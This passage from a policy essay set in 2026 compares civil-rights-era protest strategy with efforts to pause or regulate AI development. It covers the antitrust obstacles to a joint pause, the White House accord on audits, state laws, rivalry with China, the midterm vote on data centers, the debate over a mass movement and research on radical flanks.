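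Officials showed little interest in granting an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, meaning that large companies might use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that existing guidance helps companies share technical information about cyber threats. That guidance does not necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it, which a joint pause would require.

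By 30 November Amodei had concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Mayor Allen of Atlanta had made a similar argument for a federal law on restaurants. Amodei suggested independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans.

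It is harder to tell how much the AI companies want the law they ask for. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories could absorb costs that startups could not. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republican campaigns, and he helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours the industry. A rival network tied to Anthropic, Public First, supports stricter rules. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says the two networks have gone "to war" in party primaries. A movement pressing these companies therefore faces targets that also spend heavily on electing legislators.

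Some demands would hurt a company much more than others. If Sacks is right that large companies can afford audits, then audits resemble the ban on segregated restaurants, since most of the companies' business would continue. A freeze would take away the next product a company expected to sell. Compliance is also harder to check than it was in a restaurant, because outsiders cannot see what a company is training and would need auditors with access to its computers.

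### The president and his accord

President Donald Trump has some powers that Kennedy lacked. In November 2026 his Commerce Department required data center operators in five countries to get an American licence before giving foreign customers access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. So the government controls one of the industry's main supplies and is willing to restrict it, though it did so to keep computing power from China.

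Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay. In CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he says all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". On 29 September he had company leaders sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised four layers of checks:

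- controls during training and use, including checks that models do not hack other systems;
- internal teams to confirm that the controls work;
- outside auditors;
- an independent committee of each company's board to review the audits and enforce repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives the government no power to enforce it, and the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry. Some of the staff and executives who wanted a slower pace could count the outside audits as a gain. But the government gave up very little, and the companies could probably have hired auditors without the accord. Kennedy also asked businesses for voluntary action, but he was drafting a law at the same time, while Trump's officials have presented self-policing as an alternative to sweeping legislation. By the end of November the accord had produced no new law and no real enforcement.

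Other parts of the federal government were more active. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of several AI companies and expected to compel testimony from executives. The White House set up a task force to consider whether existing liability law could hold companies responsible for harm. These threats of punishment under existing laws may make a company more careful, but they give it no assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

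### Washington, the states and China

Activists in the 1960s looked to Washington to overrule state governments, whereas activists now may look to the states because Washington has refused to act. The day after Coxon's resignation, Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced what he called "first-in-the-nation AI safeguards", including his signature on two bills. The legislature had already approved the bills, so Coxon cannot have been the reason they passed, though he may have affected the timing of the announcement. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois responded to Coxon by demanding immediate action from the industry and from Washington.

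A state with a large market, such as California, can regulate the companies that operate there, but neither a state nor Congress can set terms for a laboratory in China, so a foreign AI company might overtake an American one that paused. Kennedy's government did not have this problem with segregated restaurants, because a café in Birmingham could not lose customers to one abroad.

The Cold War gave presidents some reason to end segregation, but competition with China gives Trump a reason to reject limits on AI. On 19 November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would "stifle" the technology. Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but the transcript in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) has "globalist regulation". If the transcript is right,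 he was objecting mainly to international rules, though he had already dismissed domestic ones in September.

In September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not limit how capable either country's systems may become. A treaty that did would bind both governments, as the Civil Rights Act bound restaurants, but no higher authority exists to enforce it.

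### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by a wide margin. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who argues for slowing AI, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An earlier count in The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* was 259 and 54. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes now needed to end a filibuster. But Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

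By Wiblin's count, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for it. Supporters of the Civil Rights Act also had to find 67 votes in the Senate, but Johnson was helping them. Wiblin suggests getting around the veto by adding provisions to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, and by questioning companies under oath. He expects these methods to achieve much less than he wants.

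The vote was clearer on data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI. Voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers counted differently. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval. A data center refused by one county may also just go to another, so local governments, like the companies, have difficulty binding their competitors.

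Polls differ on how much AI influenced the vote for Congress. In an NBC exit poll reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. A New York Times/Siena survey ranked AI and data centers only 19th among issues, according to *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion piece in The Blaze. Both results can be accurate because a voter can call several issues major and still care most about prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise finds that data centers mattered to over half of voters but were not the most crucial issue.

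Opposition to a data center is also different from fear of superintelligence. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. When asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that opponents were more likely to favor Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party and ideology. This association does not prove that opposition to data centers won the election for Democrats.

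Texas came closest to making a concession. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew in 2026 he said Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. An advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only". He seems to have reacted to ordinary voters in an election year. The concession did not require a radical flank, and it concerned data center construction rather than how companies test their models.

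### The argument over a mass movement

Most people who worried about dangerous AI used to work from inside companies, think tanks and governments. They helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Supporters of a mass movement take this as evidence that gains won through expert access are fragile when politicians feel no pressure from the public.

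Social Change Lab, which studies protest, argues that movements are well suited to AI because it develops quickly and affects many parts of life. It thinks they could push companies and legislators toward the caution the public already wants. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report, thinks a movement benefits from a variety of tactics if its members share a goal. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took two decades to win its first major law, which would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

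Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would probably do more harm than good. He writes that useful policy has to change with the technology, but a large movement needs a simple demand and finds it hard to give one up. A pause set at the level of a 2023 model, for example, would be unworkable now. Supporters also cannot see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths. For that reason, he expects people with stronger feelings about jobs, the environment or large corporations to take over the movement.

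Leicht also fears losing support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed opposition to it was genuine. He thinks that if wealthy funders organized such opposition, politicians could dismiss all of it as artificial. Opponents would also blame expert organizations for the protesters' worst conduct. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only where people see the two as clearly distinct, which is unlikely if they share funders. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

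The events of 2026 fit his prediction about drift quite well. The October walkout united groups with very different causes behind a demand to freeze AI, and voters who disliked data centers mostly gave reasons unrelated to extinction. His prediction about harm has less support so far. In the year after the alleged threat at OpenAI, the heads of the leading companies asked for regulation and politicians of both parties took up the cause. Those politicians might have acted sooner without the threat, but it evidently did not deter them from addressing the subject. Wiblin thinks that the accidental Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Coxon, an insider, did most to build support in Congress.

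### Newer studies of radical flanks

Research on movements other than the civil rights movement gives protesters some reason for hope if they stay unarmed, since Chenoweth and Schock found no benefit from armed groups.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group raises support for a moderate one, using online experiments about animal rights and climate change. Participants read about a moderate group alongside a radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderate group seem less radical and raised support for it, while a radical agenda alone did not. The experimenters could isolate the cause because they kept the description of the moderate group the same. But participants only read about the groups and did not experience any disruption themselves.

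For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The evidence comes from real protests rather than a laboratory, but people who noticed the protests may have differed in other ways from people who didn't.

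These experiments and surveys measure public support, not whether officials granted anything. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain's unpopular protests, in which members blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups gained ground and policy changed. That would be closer to a concession, but Insulate Britain said it had not achieved its goals, and showing that the protests caused the change would require evidence of why officials made it.

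The table compares conditions in the 1960s with those in 2026. Its last three rows list differences that should make some concessions easier today.

| Feature | Kennedy and Johnson | AI companies | US government in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Present, but gains in the North risked losses in the South | Absent; staff, customers, investors and regulators apply pressure instead | Present; many dislike data centers, but most care more about other issues |
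| Willing leader | Present from June 1963 | Present in another form: executives ask for limits that would also bind rivals | Absent in the White House; stronger in Congress and some states |
| Power to bind competitors | Present: one law covered every restaurant | Absent, and antitrust law may forbid an agreement | Present at home, absent abroad |
| Foreign rivalry | Gave a reason to concede | Gives a reason to keep going | Mostly reversed, despite talks with China |
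| Affordable demand | Present: costs fell mainly on the South | Present for audits, weaker for a long pause, absent for a freeze | Present for local limits on data centers, weaker for a national slowdown |
| Compliance that outsiders can check | Present: a customer could walk in | Weaker: auditors need access | Weaker: inspectors would need the companies' records |
| Moderate partner | Present, though its control over protesters was doubtful | Weaker: staff and outside groups have no common leadership | Weaker, for the same reason |
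| *Easier today:* speed of action | Filibusters delayed laws for months | An executive can pause training at once | The president can restrict chips without a new law |
| *Easier today:* the industry's public position | Chain stores told officials privately that they wanted a law | Leading companies ask publicly for binding rules | Legislators can cite the companies' own requests |
| *Easier today:* agreement across parties | Southern Democrats fought the bills | Rules would be likelier to survive a change of government | Almost 80 percent of Republicans want safety rules even if they slow AI, according to Wiblin |
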